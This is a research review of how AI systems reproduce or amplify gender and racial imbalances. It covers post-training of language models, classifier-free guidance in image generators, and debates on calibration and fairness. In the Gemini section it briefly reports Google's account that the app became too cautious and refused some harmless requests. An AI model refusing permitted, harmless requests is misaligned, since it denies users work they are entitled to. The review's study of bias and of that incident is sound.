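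Gadhia and colleagues found the opposite trend in their worker stories. When the prompt stated that the worker was male, the variety of the stories rose by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations after post-training. For female workers, it rose by 0.27 standard deviations after SFT but did not differ significantly from the base model after the two later stages. The studies may disagree because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and in this study the vocabulary within each story also became more varied after post-training. The tightly specified prompt may also have kept the base model's stories alike. Neither study measured whether a loss of variety removes characters of one gender more than the other.

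The evidence on calibration is more consistent. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on identical data with different methods, and found that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions, and found that expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the overconfidence depends on the conversation, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

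Factual questions are an imperfect guide to how models write stories or choose pronouns, because they have one right answer. Opinion surveys are a closer comparison, because the aim is to match the distribution of people's answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared the training stages of OLMo 2 7B and found that post-training made this match worse on two of three survey datasets.

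Annotators' preference for familiar answers may contribute to the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators favour answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's original probability, the formula for penalised reinforcement learning raises the original odds to a power above 1, as a lower temperature does. With a power of 1.5, a female share of 90% would become 96% and one of 40% would become 35%. The preference would therefore enlarge the existing majority in each occupation, whether female or male. It cannot by itself explain the results for OLMo 3, where post-training raised the female share across occupations.

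### Pronouns that follow instructions

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of assistants, found that an instruction could shift the gender balance of a model's answers without further training. The researchers tested models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The models filled in a missing pronoun for workers in 60 occupations, such as a nurse whose shift was about to end. The researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with women's share of each occupation in US labour statistics.

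When the prompt gave no instruction about gender, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 at every model size. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, it fell to about 0 when the prompt asked for an answer free of stereotypes and had the model first write out how to achieve this. It rose to nearly 1 when the prompt asked for pronouns that matched the statistics. That prompt stated the percentages, for example a 90% chance of a female pronoun, so the result shows that the model can follow the numbers it is given, but not that it knows the makeup of the workforce. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is better.

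The correlation can also stay the same while the pronouns change. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the model given the instruction about stereotypes mostly used "their" and split the remaining probability about equally between "his" and "her". After 300 steps, it gave almost no probability to "her" in any occupation, yet the correlation was still about 0. The longer training also made the model worse at matching the percentages in the other prompt. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that extended training tends to make outputs less varied.

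*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later reported the same ability in smaller models. It counted a pronoun answer beginning with "they", "their" or "them" as fair, so a model could pass by avoiding gendered pronouns.

### Animal stories with almost no female characters

A model that often avoids assigning gender can still show an imbalance when it does assign one. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) tested this with six assistants from 2024 and 2025. Each assistant received the start of a story in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and continued it for up to three sentences. The researchers used seven animals and several temperatures, then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

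Of the 23,800 stories, 41% had a male animal, 2% had a female one, and 57% used "it" or no pronoun. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, leaves out the ungendered stories.

| Writer | Ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
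| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

OLMo 3 usually did not give characters a gender, but when it did, its female share was close to the human share. The same model leaned towards women in the worker stories, so its post-training did not produce a general preference for female characters, and the result also depends on the kind of story.

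For the six models together, neutral wording explains only part of the shortage of female animals. The survey used only the river setting, where people gave 53% of the animals a gender and the models gave 34%. If neutral wording had replaced male and female animals at the same rate, the female share of all river stories would have fallen from 13.4% for people to about 9% for the models, but it fell to 2.8%. Either neutral wording replaced female animals much more often than male ones, or the models had a stronger male skew to begin with.

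Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to be neutral in order to avoid gender bias. In a University of Washington account (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can inspect few of the models. The large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI, suggests that training choices matter, but they may also differ in pre-training data. Testing the published base model of OLMo 3 on the same stories would show whether OLMo 3's neutrality came from post-training.

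How large the imbalance looks also depends on what it is compared with. According to Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, male animals appear about twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books, while the models wrote about male animals nearly 19 times as often as female ones. Survey respondents, who were readers of a data journalism site, chose male animals about three times as often. The models exaggerated the imbalance in both the books and the survey, but neither is a count of the text they trained on.

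## Image generators and the setting that pushes outputs towards the majority

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify details such as the engineer's gender and skin colour, so an image generator has to fill them in. The most common kind of generator is the diffusion model, which learns from captioned pictures. Its training rewards matching the frequencies in the data, as a language model's pre-training does. But users normally turn up a setting called the guidance scale to get better pictures, and this also changes how often each group appears.

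### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to each image and have a network predict that noise. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted noise and the actual noise. Because the error is squared, if a very noisy picture could equally well have started as a man or a woman, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a blend of the noise implied by each.

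To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The early predictions point towards a blend of all the pictures that fit the caption. As the noise falls, the picture begins to look more like a woman or more like a man, and later predictions continue in that direction. The generator therefore produces a mixture of distinct people across many images, rather than one blurred average. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes the ideal case, in which the network is correct, there are enough small steps, and the generated images have the same distribution as the training images. When the network is also given a caption, the generated images match the distribution of training images with that caption. If 70% of the pictures captioned "a photo of an engineer" show men, about 70% of the images generated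 from that caption should too.

### Guidance

Images sampled in this way are varied but often poor. Lowering the temperature improves sampled text, but the obvious equivalents in a diffusion model blur the images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol instead trained a separate classifier to estimate how probable the label was given the unfinished picture. At each sampling step, they also moved the picture in the direction that raised this probability. Strengthening this push beyond its natural size made the images more realistic but less varied.

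Ho and Salimans found a way to do this without a classifier. They removed the label from some of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. For a text prompt, the generator then uses

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt),

where w is the guidance scale. (Their own w is one lower.) The aim is to sample from

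p(x) × p(y given x)^w,

rescaled to sum to 1. Here p(x) is how common an image x is overall, and p(y given x) is how well it fits the prompt y. At w = 1, Bayes' theorem makes this the ordinary conditional distribution of images given the prompt. Above 1, images that fit the prompt well get extra weight. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) adds that this measure of fit is a true probability only if the predictions with and without the prompt are consistent with each other.

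### How guidance changes a 7-to-3 split

Suppose groups A and B appear equally often in the images overall, but 70% of the images that match a prompt show group A. The odds that a generated image shows group A are then (7/3)^w, where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the odds are 2.3 to one, which matches the 70% share. At w = 3 they are 12.7 to one, and at w = 7.5, the default in the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5, they are 575 to one. When the groups are equally common overall, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/w.

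The example assumes that all pictures in a group fit the prompt equally well. Real pictures vary, which matters because guidance gives the most weight to the best fits. Suppose every picture in group A still has a fit of 0.7, but a third of those in group B have 0.9 and the rest have 0. The average fits are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the result is very different.

| Guidance scale w | Group A's share if fit depends only on group | Group A's share if fit varies within group B |
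|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 59% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 31% |

Guidance can therefore turn a majority into a minority if the minority supplies the most typical examples.

Real generators do not follow the formula exactly, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that neither of the two standard samplers produces the formula's distribution when combined with guidance. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested prompts that gave nearly even splits without guidance, such as between animals facing left and right. In a version of the recent image model FLUX.2, one side's share grew as guidance increased, but some variety remained even at high guidance scales. In their theory, the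 side that gains is the one the generator would produce if it started from zero noise.

### Coloured digits with known frequencies

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of guidance using data with known frequencies. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, with the digits standing for occupations and the colours for genders. The share of red images rose in even steps from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. They trained a diffusion model on these images and used it to generate each digit.

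Without guidance, the shares of red digits were within about 2 percentage points of those in the training data. They moved further from the training shares as the guidance scale rose, with about two thirds of the movement between the two lowest scales. The formula also predicts that most of the change happens at low scales. If the colours are equally common overall, an 80% share would rise to 94% at w = 2 and could rise by only six more points at higher scales.

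The researchers also guided a single diffusion model with two classifiers. One was trained on the original digits, and the other on a copy of the data with every colour share reversed, so that a digit that was red in 80% of its images became red in 20%. The two classifiers pushed the model's outputs in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the direction of the drift comes from the guidance, not from a general tendency of diffusion models to exaggerate majorities.

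Kim and colleagues accordingly split the total bias in a generator's outputs into two parts:

- Model bias is the difference between a group's share at a reference scale, usually w = 1, and its target share.
- Guidance bias is the difference between the group's share at the chosen scale and its share at the reference scale.

Suppose men make up 70% of the engineers in the training data, 72% of those generated at w = 1 and 95% of those generated at w = 7.5. If the target is the training data, the model bias is 2 points and the guidance bias is 23. If the target is equal shares, the model bias is 22 points, but the guidance bias is still 23 because it doesn't depend on the target.

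### Which group gains

The coloured digits had equal numbers of red and green images overall. When the groups are unequal, and fit still depends only on the group, the formula becomes

odds at scale w = odds without prompt × (odds with prompt / odds without prompt)^w.

A group's share therefore grows if the group is more common with the prompt than without it, even if it is a minority in both cases. Suppose women make up 60% of the people a generator shows without a prompt, and 55% when the prompt names a certain job. At w = 4, the default for FLUX.2, the share of women among the people shown in that job falls to 40%.

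Kim and colleagues think something like this happens in FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. They compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each. In FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the share of the gender that forms the majority of the US workforce in 96% of tests for mostly male jobs, but in only 40% for mostly female jobs. The female share tended to fall with guidance if it started below about 63% and to rise if it started above that. In Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point was 61%.

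This suggests that both models lean towards women without a prompt. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the turning points moved to 50% and 52%, and the difference between mostly male and mostly female jobs shrank. The training data for these models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check where the lean came from. If developers added the lean to balance the outputs, it made them less balanced for many jobs at the scales people use.

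Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *How I Met Your Bias*. They trained a model on digits in which 90% of the nines had a grey background and each of the other digits usually had its own bright colour. With strong guidance, the grey backgrounds disappeared from the nines, because guidance pushes images away from the average and grey is close to the average of all the colours in the data.

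### Correcting the guidance

Kim and colleagues prove that if the measure of fit has the same distribution in each group, guidance leaves the target distribution's group shares unchanged at every scale. This condition is the independence criterion for risk scores, applied to guidance. Their method, StayFair, is designed to bring real systems closer to meeting it.

When guidance uses a separate classifier, StayFair trains that classifier with a penalty for giving the two groups different distributions of scores. The researchers tested this on CelebA by generating images of smiling or blond people at guidance scales from 0 to 13. Ordinary guidance changed the share of women by up to 20.6 percentage points for smiling people and 39.2 for blond people. StayFair reduced these changes to 3.5 and 12.4 points, a larger improvement than two existing ways of debiasing the classifier achieved.

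For blond people, however, most of the original range may have been correct. The underlying diffusion model took no label as input, so at w = 0 it generated faces in general. Women make up 58% of the people in CelebA but 93% of the blond ones. A generator that matched the data would therefore need to raise the share of women by about 35 points between w = 0 and w = 1. If the StayFair version started near 58%, its range of 12.4 points means it never got above about 70%. It kept the share steadier by reproducing only part of a real difference in the data, which is an improvement only if the goal is something other than matching the training frequencies.

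Text-to-image models have no separate classifier, so StayFair instead shifts the numbers that represent the empty prompt towards one gender until the group shares barely change with the scale. This can work because the formula raises the ratio of the odds with and without the prompt to a power. If those odds are the same, the ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

The researchers tested this version on portraits of people in 33 occupations. The table shows the average distance of the female share from 50%, at the tested scale where that distance was largest.

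| Model | Scales tested | Default scale | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 7.0 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

In FLUX.2, the female share in a typical occupation varied by 15.9 points across the guidance scales with ordinary guidance and by 8.4 with StayFair, with almost no loss of image quality. But a distance of 36 points from equal shares still means a split of about 86 to 14. Most of that distance was therefore model bias, which StayFair does not address. The improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was small partly because the tests started at a scale of 2.5 and missed the low range where the digits changed most.

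StayFair also helped models that other researchers had already debiased. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned to give balanced results at a scale of 7.5, varied by 19.3 points across the tested scales, and StayFair cut this to 9.4. The main drawback is that finding the right shift for each prompt requires generating many images. Estimating the shift from ten images reduced the range in Stable Diffusion 3 only from 9.9 points to 8.6, compared with 7.8 for the full search.

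A test at one guidance scale can miss a large imbalance at another. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a generator by its largest distance from the chosen reference across a fixed list of scales. Because this normally requires new images for every prompt and scale, they train a smaller model to predict the results.

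### The sampler

Besides guidance, the settings of the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, also matter. A sampler can take few steps or many, and it can add fresh noise along the way. Roos and colleagues found that these choices can either shrink or exaggerate the imbalance of a model whose weights stay fixed. In theory, they should not change the group shares, because with exact predictions and small enough steps, samplers with and without fresh noise draw from the same distribution.

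One of their models was trained on faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. The generated faces followed this pattern less often than the training data did when the sampler took few sampling steps, and more often when it took many. The digits with coloured backgrounds gave the same result. In these small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise.

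The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps rose from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters. Image quality stopped improving long before the share of men stopped rising. This result shows that the sampler changes the imbalance, but not whether the model amplifies it, because the researchers had no matching figure for the training data.

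Their explanation is that large steps introduce errors early on, which sometimes move an image away from the majority. Fresh noise gives the image more chances to move, and they assume that it moves towards the majority more often than away from it. This is still a hypothesis, but timing did matter in the digit experiments, where noise affected the background colours only if the sampler added it after the earliest steps and before the colour was settled.

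Roos and colleagues suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. A fair comparison with the training data would also require switching guidance off.

### Captions that do not match the prompts

Even with the right settings, a comparison can go wrong if it uses the wrong training images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in LAION, the public collection of captioned images the model was trained on. For each occupation, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as how much further the female share was from 50% in the generated images than in the training images.

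When they compared these images with training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation, amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points. But the captions contained much more information than the prompts. About 60% of them gave the person's gender through a name, a pronoun or a word like "female", and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

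These numbers are enough to show the effect. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images. Among images whose captions did not reveal gender, their share would be

(17.6 × 0.32) / (17.6 × 0.32 + 82.4 × 0.70) = 8.9%.

A model that matched its data perfectly should therefore show a woman in about 9% of its pictures when the prompt is just "a mechanic", even though women are 18% of all the mechanics it saw. Anyone who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model had doubled the imbalance.

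Seshadri and colleagues corrected the comparison in several ways.

| Prompts | Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Four short prompts | All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Four short prompts | Captions that do not reveal gender | 8.66 points |
| Four short prompts | Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Four short prompts | Similar captions that do not reveal gender | 4.35 points |
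| The training captions themselves | The same captions | 0.68 points |
| Training captions that do not reveal gender | The same captions | 2.05 points |

The mismatch in wording thus accounted for about two thirds of the amplification measured with the short prompts. The 0.68 in the fifth row understates the model's amplification, because many of the captions stated the gender, and for those captions the model showed the stated gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer figure, although details in the captions, such as a beard, may still have revealed the gender, and the model may have memorised some of the images.

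Seshadri and colleagues used a single guidance scale, so their study cannot show how much of the remaining amplification came from guidance. Guidance could still have a strong effect even though amplification was low with training captions, because a detailed caption leaves little uncertainty for guidance to exaggerate, just as clear pictures limit amplification by a classifier. A short prompt leaves much more uncertainty. The study also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones, so its averages do not cover every way in which the model departed from its data.

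Small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed the share of women in the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave 9% women, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave 65%. Each prompt has its own frequencies, so a single number for how a generator depicts attorneys would not describe most of its behaviour.

### Google's Gemini images

In February 2024, Google changed the shares of groups in its Gemini app's images without enough regard for the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), users objected to pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to the app's apparent refusal to show white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people within three weeks of launching the feature.

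In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explains the app's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan does not say how the tuning worked, or whether the app added words to users' prompts.

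The size of the error suggests that the tuning did more than multiply a group's odds by a constant, which is what a class weight does. If a group makes up 0.1% of the people in pictures that fit a historical prompt, multiplying its odds by nine raises its share only to 0.9%. The same factor would raise a share of 10% to 50%, so it could make pictures of football players much more varied while leaving pictures of the soldiers almost unchanged. The app produced Black Nazi soldiers often enough for many users to notice, so the tuning probably pushed it towards a similar range of people whatever the context.

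A language model that still gave "she" a high probability after "he adjusted his tie" would make the same kind of mistake, using the overall share of "she" instead of its share given the context. Raghavan describes the goal as showing a range of people when the prompt leaves ethnicity open and an accurate picture when it names a group or a historical setting. Accuracy on the specific prompts follows the conditional frequencies, while showing a range of people on the open ones deliberately departs from them wherever the training images for those prompts are lopsided.

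## Whether a reproduced imbalance is a failure or the right answer

Google's changes to Gemini overrode frequencies that were right for some prompts, and one could conclude that developers should leave a model's frequencies alone. On this view, a model that reproduces an imbalance has correctly done what it was trained to do, and changing its output makes its predictions less accurate. Critics variously fault the design of language models, the outcome a model learns to predict, or the distribution people compare the model with. More than one of these criticisms can apply to the same model.

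### The case for leaving the probabilities alone

A model with the lowest possible proper loss gives the true frequency for every kind of input, so any adjustment makes it less accurate. The adjustment can also hurt the people its designers want to help. For example, a disease might affect 2% of women and 0.5% of men, and a scan might be worth its risks only for people with more than a 1.5% chance of having it. An accurate model based only on sex would predict 2% for every woman, so all women would be scanned. If the sexes were equally common and a rule required equal predictions for both, the model would give everyone 1.25%. Nobody would be scanned, and doctors would miss 20 cases in every 1,000 women.

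Accuracy alone does not make a prediction fair, and the two sides of the COMPAS dispute disagreed about what else fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) tests eleven proposed statistical requirements against a case that he thinks nobody could call unfair. Each person randomly receives a place in one of two rooms and a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the number on the coin as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

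Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
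| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven requirements because room A has clearer cases than room B. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in any room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. He also argues separately for calibration, on the grounds that without it the same score would justify different beliefs about people from different groups.

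If Hedden is right, ordinary training does better on fairness than its critics suggest, since Liu and colleagues proved that minimising a proper loss leads towards group calibration. But calibration can require a model to use group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, everyone in room A has an unlabelled coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

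Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision. He compares the second problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. A city could drop the charge, but it might be better to keep it and cut poorer people's income tax. Similarly, a government might leave a risk score unchanged and instead change the threshold for acting on it, or the social conditions behind the difference in risk. He accepts that such measures are sometimes politically impossible, and that changing the algorithm may then be the best option.

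### Replies to Hedden

One can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that same coin thousands of times. Nobody can release a defendant thousands of times and count the new arrests, so a risk score depends on what other, similar people did. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that this difference matters morally, because judging people by others' behaviour may violate their right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh that right. An example about coins therefore cannot show that predictions about people need no further safeguards, such as equal error rates.

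Hedden partly anticipates this reply. In a second version of his example, the algorithm predicts loan defaults or new offences from ordinary features, and randomly assigning people to rooms can still produce unequal error rates without wronging anyone because of their room. But the rooms are still random, whereas race and gender, as Hedden acknowledges, are tied to a history of oppression and influence the features used for prediction. His examples show that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but they don't settle whether such rates are unfair between groups that society has treated unequally.

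*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the one requirement that Hedden keeps. Hu invents an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group.

| | Aged 35 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 80% | 100% |
| Black women | 80% | 60% |
| White men | 100% | 90% |
| White women | 60% | 70% |

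Among people who score 8, the average chance is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% judged by her race or age, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race tells a judge what Emily's score means only if race is the right group to judge her by. Calibration for every possible group would settle the matter, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it, because the people a predictor gets wrong also form a group.

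Minimising a loss gives a practical answer to this problem. Replacing 80% with a separate figure for each of the eight groups would cut the average squared error from 0.160 to 0.1375, so training favours the finest distinctions the data can support. Emily's figure would then be 70%, but adding another feature, such as her employment history, could change it again. The "true frequency" a model learns is always the frequency among people with the same recorded features, and developers choose those features. This weakens the claim that a well-trained model simply gives the truth about a person.

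Others doubt that any statistical test can decide what is fair. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. Narayanan (2025) treats all such measures in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* as diagnostics that may reveal a problem in the whole decision system but should never become constraints. He asks whether it would be just to detain people for crimes they might commit even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, a question that neither calibration nor equal error rates can answer.

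### Three statements about nurses

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024), the linguist Philip Resnik agrees that a language model with harmful associations is working as designed. "There is no bug to be fixed here," he writes. But he concludes that the design itself is at fault. His main example consists of three statements, all of them true in present-day America:

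- A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker. This is part of what the word means.
- A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work. This could have been otherwise, but nobody minds if a person or a model relies on it.
- A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. This could also have been otherwise, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

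A language model learns definitions, harmless regularities and unacceptable ones from the same kind of evidence. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning, and near "she" because of who does the job, and learning both associations lowers the model's cross-entropy loss. Resnik argues that training gives the model no basis for telling the three kinds apart. Developers could not solve the problem by deleting sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she", because models also learn indirect links. For example, *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely occur together in text, but both often occur with "outnumbered".

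One objection is that a language model does not apply its associations regardless of context. After "he adjusted his tie", a good model gives "she" a probability close to zero. Resnik's own first definition of bias takes this into account:

bias = 1 / D(output probabilities given the input, output probabilities ignoring the input).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a model ignores its input, D is zero and the bias is infinite. In the nurse example, the probability of "she" is 0.9 without further information. If the mention of a tie lowers that probability to 0.31, D is 1.0 and so is the bias. If a clearer clue lowers the probability to 0.01, the bias is 0.45. By this definition, a model becomes less biased as it uses context more, even if it has learned the 90% skew perfectly.

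Resnik then proposes a definition of harmful bias that compares the model's outputs with what they would be if it had no access to unacceptable information, such as a person's sex. He again takes the inverse of D, but this gives the wrong result here. If removing the person's sex changes nothing, D is zero and the formula gives infinite harmful bias. D without the inverse would work, because it would give zero in this case.

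Context also gives a model some evidence about which associations are definitions. The link between "nurse" and "she" disappears when a sentence mentions a male nurse, whereas hardly any sentence describes a nurse with no connection to healthcare. A model has to learn this difference to predict text well, so Resnik's claim is too strong for definitions. The claim is more plausible for the difference between acceptable and unacceptable regularities. Contrary evidence overrides inferences from the blue clothing and the dress in the same way, and the frequencies of these associations don't show that people object to only one of the inferences. A model can learn from other text that people object. Cross-entropy rewards it for predicting those objections, but doesn't reward it for avoiding the inferences people object to.

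Models also fail to use context when they should. Rudolph and colleagues cite tests in which ChatGPT tended to take "she" to mean a nurse rather than a doctor, even where that reading made no sense. People who defend accurate prediction should count this as an error too.

### Whether tuning can remove the associations

Developers usually deal with unwanted associations in post-training. Resnik thinks this cannot succeed, for several reasons. A small number of raters, following a company's instructions, replace the biases of an enormous number of writers with their own. Social norms keep changing. Developers also normally penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, because the associations they dislike are part of the same structure that makes the model useful.

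He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that tuned models described African Americans in positive terms but were still prejudiced against African American dialect. Jessica, in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that tuning changes a model's answers to the kinds of prompt it covers, but there are so many other ways to phrase a request that the old associations are likely to reappear.

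The OLMo 3 results support part of this argument, because post-training raised the share of female characters but largely kept the order of occupations. But Resnik's objection about the penalty does not apply to every system, since OLMo 3's developers left the penalty out of reinforcement learning.

Resnik also answers comments from reviewers and colleagues:

- **Is there evidence of harm?** He was surprised to find hardly any systematic studies of harm to real users, since nearly all the evidence comes from tests of models. He replies that signs of potential harm are enough to delay a new drug.
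- **Could models have learned the distinctions anyway?** He has no proof that they haven't. He asks for evidence beyond a model's answers, because a model can describe a distinction correctly without respecting it in other tasks.
- **Aren't people biased too?** Designers can change a model, he answers, and societies have long experience of recognising and countering human prejudice.
- **Would a redesigned model be less useful?** He thinks it quite possibly would be, at least for a time.

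The second answer makes his claim hard to test. He says benchmark scores should not settle the question without an understanding of how the model works internally, but he doesn't say what finding would prove him wrong. He does state the assumptions behind his conclusion, including that developers train one general-purpose model on a huge and largely unselected body of human text.

He suggests starting with a model that represents a word's lasting meaning separately from what the word conveys in context. The lasting meaning of "nurse" includes neither gender nor blue clothing, so this separation would not determine which regularities a model may use. Someone would still have to decide that, probably for each use of the model.

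### A health score that predicted cost well and need badly

Health systems in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

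The score was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care, and it did this equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. But cost is a poor measure of illness when access to care is unequal. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, white patients are more likely to seek treatment, so their care costs more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities.

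An accurate prediction can produce this result. Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,400 for a black patient. A perfect cost model then predicts $10,000 for a white patient with five conditions and $7,000 for a black patient with the same five. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, white patients need five conditions to qualify and black patients need eight.

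This model has no excess loss and is calibrated for cost in both groups, so it passes the one test that Hedden does not reject. The disparity appears only when the scores are compared with illness instead of cost, and more data or a larger network would not reduce it.

The example also shows that predicting the wrong outcome more accurately can make decisions worse. If the model's only input were the number of conditions, and the groups had equally many patients at each number, it would predict $1,700 per condition for everyone. Its cost predictions would be less accurate, but it would rank patients perfectly by how many conditions they had. In practice, other features would probably reflect some of the difference in access to care, so changing the outcome the model predicts is safer.

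The score's manufacturer did this with the researchers' help. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later compared three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

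A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The new target could therefore contain a weaker form of the same bias.

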